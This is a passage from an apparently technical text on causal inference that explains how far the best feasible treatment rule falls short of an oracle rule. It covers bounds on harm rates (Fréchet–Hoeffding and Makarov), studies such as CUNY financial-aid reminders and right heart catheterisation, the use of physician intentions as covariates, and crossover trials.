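The two-question tree did as well as the unrestricted forest, so limiting the rule to two questions seems to have lost almost nothing here. But the standard errors are $26 to $28, so the ranking is tentative. The one-question tree was also unstable. It assigned treatment to high-school graduates in six of the ten folds and to people with children in the other four.

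Athey, Keleher and Spiess compared targeting by estimated effect with targeting by need in a field experiment at the City University of New York. The university randomly chose students to receive texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. Among 25,167 students in 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37 to 43 percent. Athey and colleagues found no evidence that reminders discouraged anyone from applying, so if reminders are free, the best rule is to send them to everyone. If the university can remind only some students, the sign of τ(x) does not help it choose among them, and an error in τ̂(x) matters only if it moves a student across the cut-off for receiving a reminder.

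They estimated how much of the full gain the university would keep by reminding half the students:

| Students who receive reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Random half | 50% |
| Half least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Half with the largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Half with the largest effects according to a simple model of baseline risk | 75% |

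Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need help most worked worse than sending them to students chosen at random. The reminders had little effect on students who were unlikely to apply and worked best on those who were fairly close to applying. The simple model reproduces part of this pattern by assuming that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor. If the factor were 1.3, a reminder would raise a 50 percent chance of applying by 6.5 percentage points, but a 10 percent chance by only 2.6 points and a 90 percent chance by 2.1.

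The causal forest makes no such assumption, but its estimates were noisy. Athey and colleagues checked them by regressing actual outcomes on the estimated effects, which should give a slope of 1 if the estimates are well calibrated and 0 if they are pure noise. Across the two years of the experiment, the slopes ranged from 0.55 to 0.79, so the estimates reflected real differences between students but exaggerated them. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two methods' shares of the gain also overlap, at 60 to 77 percent for the forest and 67 to 84 percent for the simple model.

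The simple model would do worse if effects varied in ways that baseline risk does not capture. In simulations based on the same students, the simple model performed well when effects varied about as much as the forest had estimated. When Athey and colleagues tripled that variation, the forest did best. With half as many students, the forest had a clear advantage only when the variation was very large.

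## How far the first-best rule falls short of the oracle

The value gap, V(oracle) − V(π*), is the loss that remains even when a planner knows τ(x) exactly. Its formula is simple but depends on the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0), so data usually give only a range for the gap.

### The gap at a single x

Among people with characteristics x, let G(x) be the mean gain from treatment, counting everyone who does not gain as zero. Let L(x) be the mean loss, counting everyone who does not lose as zero:

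G(x) = E[max{Y(1) − Y(0), 0} | X = x],

L(x) = E[max{Y(0) − Y(1), 0} | X = x].

The CATE is the difference between them, τ(x) = G(x) − L(x). Compared with treating nobody, the oracle rule collects all the gains and none of the losses, so its value at x is μ₀(x) + G(x). Compared with treating everyone, it avoids all the losses, so the same value also equals μ₁(x) + L(x). The first-best rule achieves μ₁(x) if it treats the group, which leaves it L(x) short of the oracle, and μ₀(x) if it does not, which leaves it G(x) short. It treats only when G(x) is larger than L(x), so the shortfall is always the smaller of the two:

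V(oracle) − V(π*) = E[ min{G(X), L(X)} ].

In the earlier training course example, half the workers lose $40 a day and half gain $60. L is therefore $20, G is $30 and the gap is $20, which matches the difference between the oracle's $130 and the first-best rule's $110.

For a yes-or-no outcome, every gain or loss has size 1. G(x) is then the share of people the treatment helps, L(x) is the share it hurts, and the gap is the share for whom the first-best rule makes the wrong choice. With other outcomes, the gap and the share of wrong choices can be very different. In the earlier example, a policy costs 99 of every 100 workers $10 a month and brings the other one $2,000. The first-best rule makes the wrong choice for 99 percent of workers, but the gap is only $9.90 per worker.

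The gap at x is zero only if G(x) or L(x) is zero, meaning that x fixes the sign of any effect. In general, since G(x) + L(x) is the mean absolute effect,

min{G(x), L(x)} = ½ × ( E[ |Y(1) − Y(0)| | X = x ] − |τ(x)| ).

The gap is therefore large when individual effects are large but mostly cancel out. Let s be the standard deviation of individual effects at x. If τ(x) is zero, the gap is half the mean absolute effect, which is at most s/2. Otherwise, the gap is at most s²/(4|τ(x)|).

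The gap is large in Vegetabile's first model. The CATE is 1 for everyone, so the first-best rule treats everyone and gains an average of 1 per person. But individual effects at each x have a standard deviation of about 2.83. If the traits are normally distributed, the oracle would gain about 1.70 per person by not treating those whom treatment would harm.

### Bounds for yes-or-no outcomes

Let h be the share of people at x whom the treatment hurts. The two recovery rates then determine the shares of the other three response types:

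| Kind of person | Share |
|---|---|
| Hurt by the treatment | h |
| Helped by the treatment | h + μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) |
| Recovers either way | μ₀(x) − h |
| Does not recover either way | 1 − μ₁(x) − h |

None of these shares can be negative, so

max{0, μ₀(x) − μ₁(x)} ≤ h ≤ min{μ₀(x), 1 − μ₁(x)}.

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Every h between them gives four possible shares that add up to 1 and reproduce both recovery rates, so the bounds are sharp, meaning that data on characteristics, treatments and outcomes cannot narrow them. Kallus proves that averaging them over x gives sharp bounds on the harm rate in the whole population.

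The gap equals h where the first-best rule treats and the share helped where it does not. In both cases it can be anything from zero to the smallest of μ₁(x), 1 − μ₁(x), μ₀(x) and 1 − μ₀(x). For the clinic, this gives:

| Patients | First-best choice | People for whom it is wrong | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Treat | Those the treatment hurts | 0 to 0.3 |
| Mild | Do not treat | Those the treatment would help | 0 to 0.1 |
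| All | | | 0 to 0.2 |

The first-best rule has a value of 0.65, so the oracle's value lies between 0.65 and 0.85. Knowing every patient's response in advance would therefore lead to between 0 and 200 more recoveries per 1,000 patients than the first-best rule does. The upper bound is four times the first-best rule's own gain over treating nobody.

If the clinic did not record severity, it would see a recovery rate of 0.60 with and without treatment. The best value it could achieve would be 0.60, and it would know only that the oracle's value lies between 0.60 and 1.00. Recording severity raises the lower end of this range by 0.05 and lowers the upper end by 0.15. The oracle's true value stays the same because it does not depend on what the clinic records.

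The lower limit on the gap is zero at every x, so a planner can never prove from data on a yes-or-no outcome that the oracle would do better than the first-best rule, however many records they collect. The upper limit depends on the CATE and on how common each outcome is. Given the CATE τ(x), the gap is at most (1 − |τ(x)|)/2, so when τ(x) is zero the first-best rule could be wrong for up to half the group. But if 98 percent of patients survive without treatment and 99 percent survive with it, the rule is wrong for at most 1 percent.

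### How plausible the extremes are

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* that the limits are attainable only in special populations. The harm rate at x reaches its upper limit only if there are no patients who would recover with or without treatment, or none who would fail to recover with or without it. It reaches its lower limit only if the treatment hurts nobody or helps nobody. For the clinic's gap to be 0.2, the treatment would have to prevent recovery in every severe patient who would recover untreated, and bring about recovery in every mild patient who would not recover untreated.

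This seems unlikely for most diseases. Wu and colleagues note that a patient's underlying health affects both potential outcomes, so patients who would do well without treatment also tend to do well with it, which makes Y(0) and Y(1) positively correlated. Among severe patients, the two recovery rates are compatible with correlations from −0.53, where the treatment hurts 30 percent, to 0.80, where it hurts nobody. If the outcomes were independent within each severity group, the treatment would hurt 18 percent of severe patients and help 8 percent of mild ones. The gap would then be 0.13 and the oracle's value 0.78.

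Wu and colleagues are equally wary of the lower limit, which they call overly optimistic. The harm rate is zero only if the correlation is the highest that the recovery rates allow. If the correlation is any lower, the treatment hurts some severe patients even though their CATE is positive. Zero may still be realistic for a treatment with no obvious way of doing harm, such as a reminder to apply for financial aid.

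### Bounds for outcomes with many values

Earnings and blood pressure can take many values, so the harm rate needs a more general formula. Choose any level y. Everyone with Y(1) at or below y and Y(0) above y is worse off with the treatment. If 15 percent of people would be at or below y with treatment and only 1 percent without it, then at least 14 percent must be in this position. Similarly, nobody with Y(0) at or below y and Y(1) at or above y is worse off. Taking the most informative y for each argument gives

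max over y of {P(Y(1) ≤ y) − P(Y(0) ≤ y)} ≤ harm rate,

harm rate ≤ 1 − max over y of {P(Y(0) ≤ y) − P(Y(1) < y)}.

These are the Makarov bounds. *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2010) traces them to a question Andrey Kolmogorov asked about sums of two random variables, which Makarov answered in 1981. With covariates, averaging the bounds computed at each x generally gives a narrower range. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) describes them as the central tool for bounding the distribution of individual effects.

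Fan and Park state their bounds for continuous outcomes. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) warns that when outcomes are discrete, so that Y(1) and Y(0) can tie, the lower bound can be too loose and the upper bound can be invalid. The bounds above allow for ties and follow a theorem by Kaji and Cao (2023), in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*. For yes-or-no outcomes, they reduce to the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

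The Makarov bounds limit the share of people who lose, but the value gap also depends on how much they lose. Firpo and Ridder explain in *Bounds on functionals of the distribution treatment effects* that the bounds are sharp at each point of the distribution taken separately. The joint distribution that minimises the share who lose anything need not also minimise the share who lose more than $50. Combining the Makarov bounds for losses of every size can therefore give too wide a range for the gap.

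A different argument gives the exact range. Suppose two people have treated outcomes of 10 and 30 and untreated outcomes of 20 and 40, but nobody knows which treated outcome belongs with which untreated one.

| Pairing of (Y(1), Y(0)) | People hurt | First-best value | Oracle's value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like with like: (10, 20) and (30, 40) | 2 of 2 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Opposites: (10, 40) and (30, 20) | 1 of 2 | 30 | 35 | 5 |

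Pairing opposites increases the gap because the person with the worse treated outcome now has the better untreated outcome, which the oracle can choose instead. The same reasoning applies to any two people in a population, so the gap is smallest when Y(1) and Y(0) rank people in the same order and largest when they rank them in opposite orders. Fan and Park prove a general result that implies this. The pattern does not extend to the harm rate, which fell in the example while the gap rose.

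### Two normal distributions

A short calculation gives the oracle values and harm rates reported earlier for Cerulli and Caracciolo's simulation. Treated outcomes have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 65, and untreated outcomes have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. The first-best rule is always to treat, though a risk-averse decision maker might not.

If Y(1) and Y(0) are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the individual effect is also normal, with mean 45 and variance

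s² = 65² + 10² − 2ρ × 65 × 10.

According to Wu and colleagues, the harm rate is then Φ(−45/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Because the first-best rule treats everyone, the gap is the mean loss, which for a normal effect is

L = s × φ(45/s) − 45 × Φ(−45/s),

where φ is the standard normal density. When the outcomes are independent, s is 65.8 and 45/s is 0.684. The harm rate is Φ(−0.684), or 24.7 percent, and

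L = 65.8 × 0.3157 − 45 × 0.2469 = 20.76 − 11.11 = 9.65.

The oracle's expected value is therefore 84.65. The gap L is smallest at a correlation of 1, which pairs high values with high values. There s is 55 and L is 15.70 − 9.30 = 6.40. The gap is largest at a correlation of −1, which pairs high values with low ones and raises s to 75 and L to 24.99 − 12.34 = 12.65.

The Makarov bounds give the range of harm rates. The difference between the two distribution functions is greatest where their densities cross, at y ≈ 8.1 and y ≈ 49.7.

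| y | Share with Y(1) ≤ y | Share with Y(0) ≤ y | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 15.16% | 1.42% | At least 13.74% are worse off with treatment |
| 49.7 | 34.88% | 97.58% | At least 62.70% are better off, so at most 37.30% are worse off |

Fan and Park's closed formula for normal outcomes gives the same limits. Both lie outside the range of 21 to 27 percent that results from pairing treated and untreated outcomes in the same or opposite rank order. The joint distribution with the fewest people hurt pairs the worst 13.7 percent of treated outcomes with the best untreated outcomes, and pairs the rest so that treatment helps. The one with the most people hurt pairs the worst 37.3 percent of treated outcomes with better untreated outcomes.

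| How Y(1) and Y(0) go together | Harm rate | Value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Like with like | 21% | 6.4 (smallest possible) |
| Independently | 25% | 9.7 |
| Opposites | 27% | 12.7 (largest possible) |
| With the fewest people hurt | 14% (smallest possible) | 10.3 |
| With the most people hurt | 37% (largest possible) | 11.6 |

The harm rate is a poor guide to the gap. When treatment hurts as few people as possible, the gap is larger than when the two potential outcomes are independent, because the people hurt lose about 75 on average. When people with higher untreated outcomes also have higher treated outcomes, treatment hurts 50% more people, but they lose only about 31 on average.

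Unlike the clinic data, these data would prove that the oracle does better than the first-best rule by at least 6.4. Treatment raises the mean by 45, but it must make some people worse off, because about 15 percent of treated outcomes are below 8, compared with about 1 percent of untreated ones. In general, the smallest possible gap is zero only if one potential outcome is at least as good as the other at every percentile. A yes-or-no outcome always meets this condition.

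The first-best rule still does well in this example. It gains 45 over treating nobody, while the oracle gains between 51.4 and 57.7, so the first-best rule achieves 78 to 88 percent of the oracle's gain. At the clinic, the range is 20 to 100 percent.

With independent outcomes, the gap in this example grows as τ approaches zero and shrinks as outcomes become less spread out. If the mean treated outcome were 30 instead of 75, τ would be zero and the gap would rise from 9.7 to 26.2. If the mean stayed at 75 but the standard deviation of treated outcomes fell to 10, the gap would be less than 0.01.

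### Better covariates in Kallus's simulation

Kallus simulates a yes-or-no outcome and varies how well seven recorded characteristics predict it. The characteristics divide people into four equal groups, which differ in their more likely outcome:

- a good outcome either way
- a bad outcome either way
- a good outcome only with treatment
- a good outcome only without treatment

A parameter β controls how reliable these tendencies are. The chance that a person's outcome under a given treatment goes against the group's tendency is p = 1/(1 + e^β), which is 1/2 when β is 0 and approaches 0 as β grows. Kallus's bounds place the harm rate of treating everyone between (1 − 2p)/4 and (1 + 2p)/4, and the gap between 0 and p.

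| β | p | Harm rate if everyone is treated | Gap between the oracle and first-best rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 0 to 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

As the characteristics become more informative, the range for the harm rate narrows to the single value 0.25, because treating everyone harms the whole fourth group. The gap between the first-best rule and the oracle shrinks to zero, because the first-best rule can identify that group and leave it untreated.

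### Estimating harm rates from real data

The lower limit on the harm rate of treating everyone is the mean of max{−τ(X), 0}. Using estimated effects in this formula tends to overstate the limit. If a treatment had no effect on anyone, sampling error would still make the estimate τ̂(x) negative for some groups, and the formula would give a positive limit when the true one is zero.

Kallus instead uses τ̂ only to choose which groups to count and measures their average loss with cross-fitted doubly robust scores. If τ̂ picks the wrong groups, the method may miss some harm or include people whom the treatment helps on average. Both mistakes lower the estimated lower limit, and mistakes in τ̂ likewise raise the estimated upper limit, so both limits remain valid apart from sampling error. Kallus calls this property double validity, which requires either the outcome model or the propensity model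 to be right.

The method was first applied to a large French experiment on help for unemployed people, which compared standard benefits, counselling by a public provider and counselling by a private one. The outcome was finding work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might well have made the change if it saved money. The lower bound on the harm rate of this change was zero without covariates, but with them both the bound and its confidence limit were above zero, so the change must leave some people unemployed who would find work with the private provider. The same was true of moving everyone from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

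Kallus describes the covariates in this study as somewhat uninformative, but they were enough to prove harm. The proof depends on finding groups with a negative CATE. The first-best rule would leave those groups in their existing programme, so better targeting could prevent the harm identified in this way. Whether the first-best rule would itself leave some people worse off remains unknown, because the lower limit on harm under that rule is always zero.

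Wu and colleagues estimated the harm rate of right heart catheterisation, in which doctors insert a catheter into the pulmonary artery. Their data covered 5,735 critically ill patients at five medical centres between 1989 and 1994, of whom 2,184 had the procedure within 24 hours of entering intensive care. Physicians chose who received it, so they assumed unconfoundedness given 72 covariates. The procedure lowered 30-day survival by an estimated 5.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The estimated harm rate was between 7.4 and 29.0 percent. If Y(0) and Y(1) are not negatively correlated, the upper limit falls to 20.7 percent.

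The share helped equals the share hurt plus the average effect, so between 1.9 and 23.5 percent of patients would have survived only with the catheter. The lower figure is also the estimated gain of the first-best rule over never using the catheter, or 19 more survivors per 1,000 patients. This gain comes from groups whose CATE appears to be positive. Since the standard error of the average effect is 13 per 1,000, the evidence for using the catheter selectively instead of not at all is weak.

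Studies of credit have also found both benefits and harms. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment* (2024) uses covariates to obtain statistically significant bounds on the shares of people helped and hurt by wider access to microcredit. Researchers had long debated such mixed effects in theory but found them hard to estimate.

Kaji and Cao bound treatment effects within groups defined by Y(0), such as the people who would be poorest without the treatment. In one of their examples, untreated outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while treated outcomes have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Because treatment compresses the distribution, at least 80 percent of those with the lowest 30 percent of untreated outcomes gain, and about 80 percent of those in the top tenth lose, whatever the joint distribution.

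They applied similar bounds to a microfinance experiment in rural Ethiopia, where researchers randomly assigned access to loans by locality. Access raised the average value of livestock by 227 Birr, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −12 to 470. The bounds were more informative about the poor. For example, among people whose livestock value without access would be in roughly the bottom 30 percent, the mean effect was positive and statistically significant, whatever the joint distribution.

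A planner cannot apply a rule based on Y(0), because its value is not yet known when the planner decides whom to treat. Kaji and Cao treat Y(0) as a stand-in for wealth before the loans, on the assumption that few households would move far up or down the wealth ranking without them. With an assumed cost of 100 Birr per person, the planner would maximize worst-case welfare by offering loans to everyone with livestock worth less than 9,200 Birr, about 96 percent of the population. To apply this rule, the planner would need a record of each household's livestock before the loans, but the surveys in this experiment did not link such records to later outcomes.

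## What extra information and assumptions can narrow the gap

The oracle's value does not depend on what a clinic records, so the gap shrinks only when the feasible rule improves. Recording a variable that predicts who benefits from treatment can improve the rule. Other evidence narrows the range of gaps consistent with the data without changing the rule or its value. An assumption about the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0) also leaves both unchanged, but it can reduce the range to a single number.

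### What a new marker adds

Suppose a clinic could record one more fact about its severe patients, either a gene variant or a frailty score. Either one would divide these patients into two equal groups whose recovery rates average 0.4 with treatment and 0.3 without it.

| Marker | Group | μ₁ | μ₀ | CATE | First-best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene variant | Present | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 | Treat |
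| Gene variant | Absent | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | Do not treat |
| Frailty score | Robust | 0.70 | 0.55 | +0.15 | Treat |
| Frailty score | Frail | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 | Treat |

With the gene test, the clinic treats only the carriers, and recovery among severe patients rises from 0.40 to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. The frailty score predicts recovery much better than the gene does, but it never changes the decision, so recovery stays at 0.40. In general, where τ(x) is positive, recording a marker M raises the value at x by

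E[ max{−τ(x, M), 0} | X = x ],

which is the average loss the clinic avoids by no longer treating groups with a negative CATE. For the gene variant this is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Both markers nevertheless narrow the possible gap:

| The clinic records | First-best value, severe patients | Gap | Oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 0.40 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| Severity and gene variant | 0.50 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
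| Severity and frailty | 0.40 | 0 to 0.175 | 0.40 to 0.575 |

The frailty score lowers the upper limit on what the oracle could achieve but does not change treatment. Cai (2012) uses covariates in this way in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* to tighten limits on benefit and harm without further assumptions. Dawid and Senn (2023) point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that a covariate in the trial data can tighten the limits even if the physician cannot observe it in the next patient. But it cannot improve that patient's treatment, and the physician has to rely on the average effect.

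### Intended treatment as a covariate

Physicians often notice things that no record contains, such as how a patient looks or sounds. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, propose asking the physician before each decision which treatment they would choose, and using the answer as another covariate, I. It equals 1 if the physician (or the patient, where patients choose) intends treatment. A rule based on x and I can ignore I and use the first-best rule based on x, or it can always follow I, which reproduces current practice. The best rule based on both therefore does at least as well as either.

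To find that rule, a planner needs the mean of each potential outcome in each intention group. Outside a trial, people receive the treatment they intend, so the records show Y(1) only for those with I = 1 and Y(0) only for those with I = 0. A standard trial assigns treatment regardless of intention and rarely records it, so it gives only the averages over both groups. Combining the two sources supplies what each lacks. Among people with the same x,

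μ₁ = P(I = 1) × E[Y(1) | I = 1] + P(I = 0) × E[Y(1) | I = 0].

The trial gives the left-hand side. The first product on the right equals E[TY] outside the trial, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the share of all patients who receive the treatment and recover. Solving for the missing mean, and doing the same for μ₀, gives

E[Y(1) | I = 0] = (μ₁ − E[TY]) / P(T = 0),

E[Y(0) | I = 1] = (μ₀ − E[(1 − T)Y]) / P(T = 1),

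where everything except μ₁ and μ₀ comes from the non-trial records. Dawid and Senn derive this formula, as do Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*.

Suppose severe patients in a trial recover at the usual rates of 0.4 with treatment and 0.3 without it. At hospitals outside the trial, physicians treat half of such patients. Of all the severe patients there, 30 percent are treated and recover, and 25 percent are untreated and recover. The missing means are (0.40 − 0.30)/0.5 = 0.2 for recovery with treatment among the untreated patients, and (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.1 for recovery without treatment among the treated patients.

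| Physician intends | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without treatment | CATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| No treatment | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Following intentions gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. Treating every severe patient, the best rule based on severity alone, gives 0.40.

The hospital records are badly confounded, but comparing their average effect with the trial's would not reveal it. In the records, treated patients recover at a rate of 0.6 and untreated patients at 0.5, and the difference of 0.1 equals the effect found in the trial. The confounding shows up only in the recovery rates themselves, since treated patients recover at a rate of 0.6 outside the trial and 0.4 in it.

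This confounding also makes the intentions useful. If treatment were unconfounded given x, both intention groups would have the same mean outcome under each treatment, and therefore the same CATE, so the best rule would ignore I. Some physicians insist that they choose better because they see something the records miss. Stensrud and colleagues point out that if these physicians are right, unconfoundedness fails, and investigators were not justified in relying on it to learn a rule from those physicians' records.

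Intentions can also be informative because they are wrong. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician. Some women were admitted to elite teaching wards because their doctors expected complications, and Semmelweis noticed that these women were dying more often of childbed fever. Physicians on those wards came straight from autopsies without washing their hands. For some patients, the best rule would have been to do the opposite of what their doctors intended.

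It is still uncertain how much intentions add in practice. Stensrud and colleagues studied prompt admission to intensive care with data on 13,011 deteriorating patients at 48 UK hospitals, using bed occupancy as an instrument in place of a trial. Seven-day survival was 86 percent under current practice. They estimated that it would be 93 percent under a rule based on age, sex and an organ failure score, and 97 percent if the rule also used the doctor's intention. But the 95 percent confidence intervals were 40 to 100 percent for the first rule and 77 to 100 percent for the second, so the data do not establish that either rule would improve on current practice.

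### When intentions can be trusted

The formula assumes that the trial and non-trial patients come from the same population and have the same mix of intentions. Dawid and Senn consider this highly implausible. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs. Its two sub-studies had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed in important ways at the start, and outcomes differed between the sub-studies even among patients who took the same drug.

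In the example, the formula divides by 0.5, so it doubles any error in μ₁. The decision not to treat patients whose physicians intend no treatment is still fairly safe, because they would gain from treatment only if μ₁ outside the trial were above 0.55 instead of 0.40. Some mismatches are also detectable. If μ₁ in the trial had been 0.25, the formula would have given a negative recovery rate, showing that the two sets of patients were not comparable.

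A preference trial avoids the problem. Investigators first ask each patient whether they want treatment, then randomly assign them to treatment, no treatment or their own choice. If they record this preference, I, in every arm, it becomes an ordinary covariate and they no longer need the formula.

Even then, physicians may start to choose differently once they know a rule will use their answers. The problem gets worse with repeated decisions. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, argue that people who cannot act on their intentions have little reason to form them, and may report them unreliably after being overruled several times. They propose leaving the physician in charge until a computed rule would do better, and not asking for the physician's recommendations after that point. For chronic back pain, for example, the physician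 might choose between the drug duloxetine and self-care. Three months later, a rule would choose between exercise with manual therapy and a psychological therapy, taking into account the physician's recommendation at that point. If the planner knows the true means, the best rule of this type does at least as well as physicians alone or a rule based on records alone.

### Tighter limits on benefit and harm

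Combining trial and non-trial data also narrows the range of possible harm rates. The trial alone allows any harm rate from 0 to 30 percent among severe patients (the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds). Computing the same bounds within each intention group and averaging gives a narrower range:

| Physician intends | Share of severe patients | Hurt by treatment | Helped by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.5 | 0 to 10% | 50 to 60% |
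| No treatment | 0.5 | 30 to 50% | 0 to 20% |
| **All severe patients** | | **15 to 30%** | **25 to 40%** |

The combined data therefore rule out population A, in which the treatment hurts nobody, but not population B.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived these limits directly, without intention groups. If r is the recovery rate outside the trial, the share helped is at least the largest of

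0, μ₁ − μ₀, r − μ₀ and μ₁ − r,

and at most the smallest of

μ₁, 1 − μ₀, E[TY] + E[(1 − T)(1 − Y)] and μ₁ − μ₀ + E[T(1 − Y)] + E[(1 − T)Y].

In the example r is 0.55, so the lower limit on the share of patients whom the treatment helps is r − μ₀ = 0.25. Moving from treating nobody to the hospitals' current practice would raise recovery by 25 percentage points, and each additional recovery requires a patient whom the treatment helps. The upper limit is μ₁ = 0.40. Subtracting the average effect of 0.10 from both limits gives a range of 0.15 to 0.30 for the share harmed.

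Sarvet and Stensrud prove that non-trial data raise the lower limit on harm if and only if they also make a better rule possible. Both happen when the CATE has opposite signs in the two intention groups. In the example, the lower limit on harm and the recovery rate both rise by 15 points, which is the share of patients whose physicians intend no treatment (0.5) multiplied by those patients' average loss from treatment (0.3). Knowing the gene variant also raises both. The lower limit on harm from treating all severe patients becomes 10 percent, and their recovery rate rises by 10 points.

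Occasionally the combined data give an exact answer. Dawid and Senn analyse an example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl in which men and women recover at the same rates in a trial, 0.49 with treatment and 0.21 without it. Outside the trial, 70 percent of each sex choose treatment.

| | Treated and recover | Untreated and recover | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49% | 21% | 49% | 21% |
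| Women | 19% | 21% | 28% | 0% |

The formula implies that men who choose treatment would never recover without it, and that men who decline it would never recover with it. The exact figures depend on this kind of certainty. Dawid and Senn show that the upper and lower limits meet only if a person's intention perfectly predicts the outcome under at least one treatment. They add that it would be more useful to ask the next patient which option he or she prefers. Among men, 70 percent recover if they follow their own preferences, compared with 49 percent if all are treated.

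### Assuming how the two outcomes go together

With trial data alone, a researcher can still arrive at a single harm rate by making an assumption about the joint distribution. For the severe patients, three common assumptions give these results:

| Assumption | Hurt | Helped | Oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 30% | 10 to 40% | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| No one is harmed | 0% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Ranks are preserved | 0% | 10% | 0.40 |
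| Outcomes are independent given severity | 18% | 28% | 0.58 |

None of these assumptions changes the first-best rule or its value.

The assumption that no one is harmed, also called monotonicity, implies that the first-best rule matches the oracle. A negative CATE in any group refutes this assumption, so it cannot hold for the clinic's mild patients. Tian and Pearl give another test, which combines data from inside and outside the trial. If the treatment never hurts anyone, the recovery rate outside the trial must lie between the trial's two rates, since treating some patients cannot do worse than treating none or better than treating all. The hospitals' rate of 0.55 lies outside the range from 0.3 to 0.4, so the treatment must hurt some patients. A rate within the range would not prove that the treatment hurts nobody. If physicians chose patients for treatment by tossing a coin, the rate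 would be 0.35 in both population A, where nobody is hurt, and population B, where 30 percent are.

The gap is as small as possible under rank preservation, the assumption that people's outcomes would rank in the same order with treatment as without it. For a yes-or-no outcome with a positive CATE, this amounts to assuming that treatment harms no one.

A trial without covariates can never refute rank preservation, because any two distributions can be paired by rank. Adding a covariate sometimes makes refutation possible. Carriers of the gene variant recover more often than other severe patients if treated and less often if untreated, so severe patients as a whole cannot keep their ranks. A researcher could respond by assuming that ranks hold within each gene group, but the data could not test that assumption.

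If the two potential outcomes are independent given x, the harm rate at each x is μ₀(1 − μ₁), but the overall rate this implies depends on which covariates x contains. In the example with intentions, assuming independence given both severity and intention implies a harm rate of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 22 percent, compared with 18 percent given severity alone. Both figures lie within the range of 15 to 30 percent, so we cannot tell from the data which is right, if either is.

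Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, give independence a firmer basis by considering outcomes that remain partly random even when every cause is fixed. In their models, Y(1) and Y(0) are independent given all the causes, but usually not given x, because an unrecorded cause such as frailty can lower both. They prove that this randomness alone does not change Tian and Pearl's limits. The limits do narrow if researchers also assume that no patient's outcome is ever certain. If every severe patient's chance of recovery is between 5 and 95 percent, both with and without treatment, the trial's range for the harm rate narrows from 0–30 percent to about 4–27 percent.

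### Trying both treatments on the same person

In a crossover trial, each participant receives both treatments at different times and in random order. A single-patient trial alternates them several times in one person. Both designs measure the same person's outcome under each treatment, but in different periods. The difference between these outcomes equals the individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0), only if the person's condition is stable and nothing carries over from one period to the next. These assumptions can be reasonable for chronic pain or high blood pressure, but they cannot hold if the outcome is death or a permanent cure.

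Random variation between periods also makes it harder to learn a patient's own treatment effect. Suppose a painkiller improves patients' scores by 1 point on average, individual effects have a standard deviation of 1, and each score varies randomly from period to period with a standard deviation of 2. A patient tries the drug once and the placebo once, and does 3 points worse on the drug. The difference between the two scores has a noise variance of 2² + 2² = 8, while the true effects have a variance of 1. If the noise and the true effects are normally distributed, the best prediction of this patient's effect is only 1/(1 + 8) of the way from the average of +1 to the observed −3, or about +0.56, so the patient should still take the drug. If eight such comparisons averaged −3, the noise variance would be 1 and the prediction would be −1, so the patient should stop.

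Results like these raise the value of the feasible rule because they are available before the next decision. They help only if stable differences between people exist. Dawid and Senn describe a study that compared two formulations of a drug by giving each participant both of them twice. The repetition let the investigators separate lasting individual differences from chance variation, and they found no evidence of lasting differences. The average over all participants was a better guide to each person than that person's own results.

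### Prediction intervals for individual effects

A confidence interval for τ(x) shrinks towards a point as data accumulate, even if individual effects at x vary widely. In *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, Lei and Candès (2020) instead construct intervals meant to contain Y(1) − Y(0). They fit a model to part of the treated records to predict a range for Y(1) from x. In the remaining treated records, they measure how far outcomes fall outside the predicted ranges, then widen every range enough to contain the desired share of outcomes. Weighting these remaining records by 1/e(x) makes them represent the whole population. The same procedure with the untreated records gives a range for Y(0).

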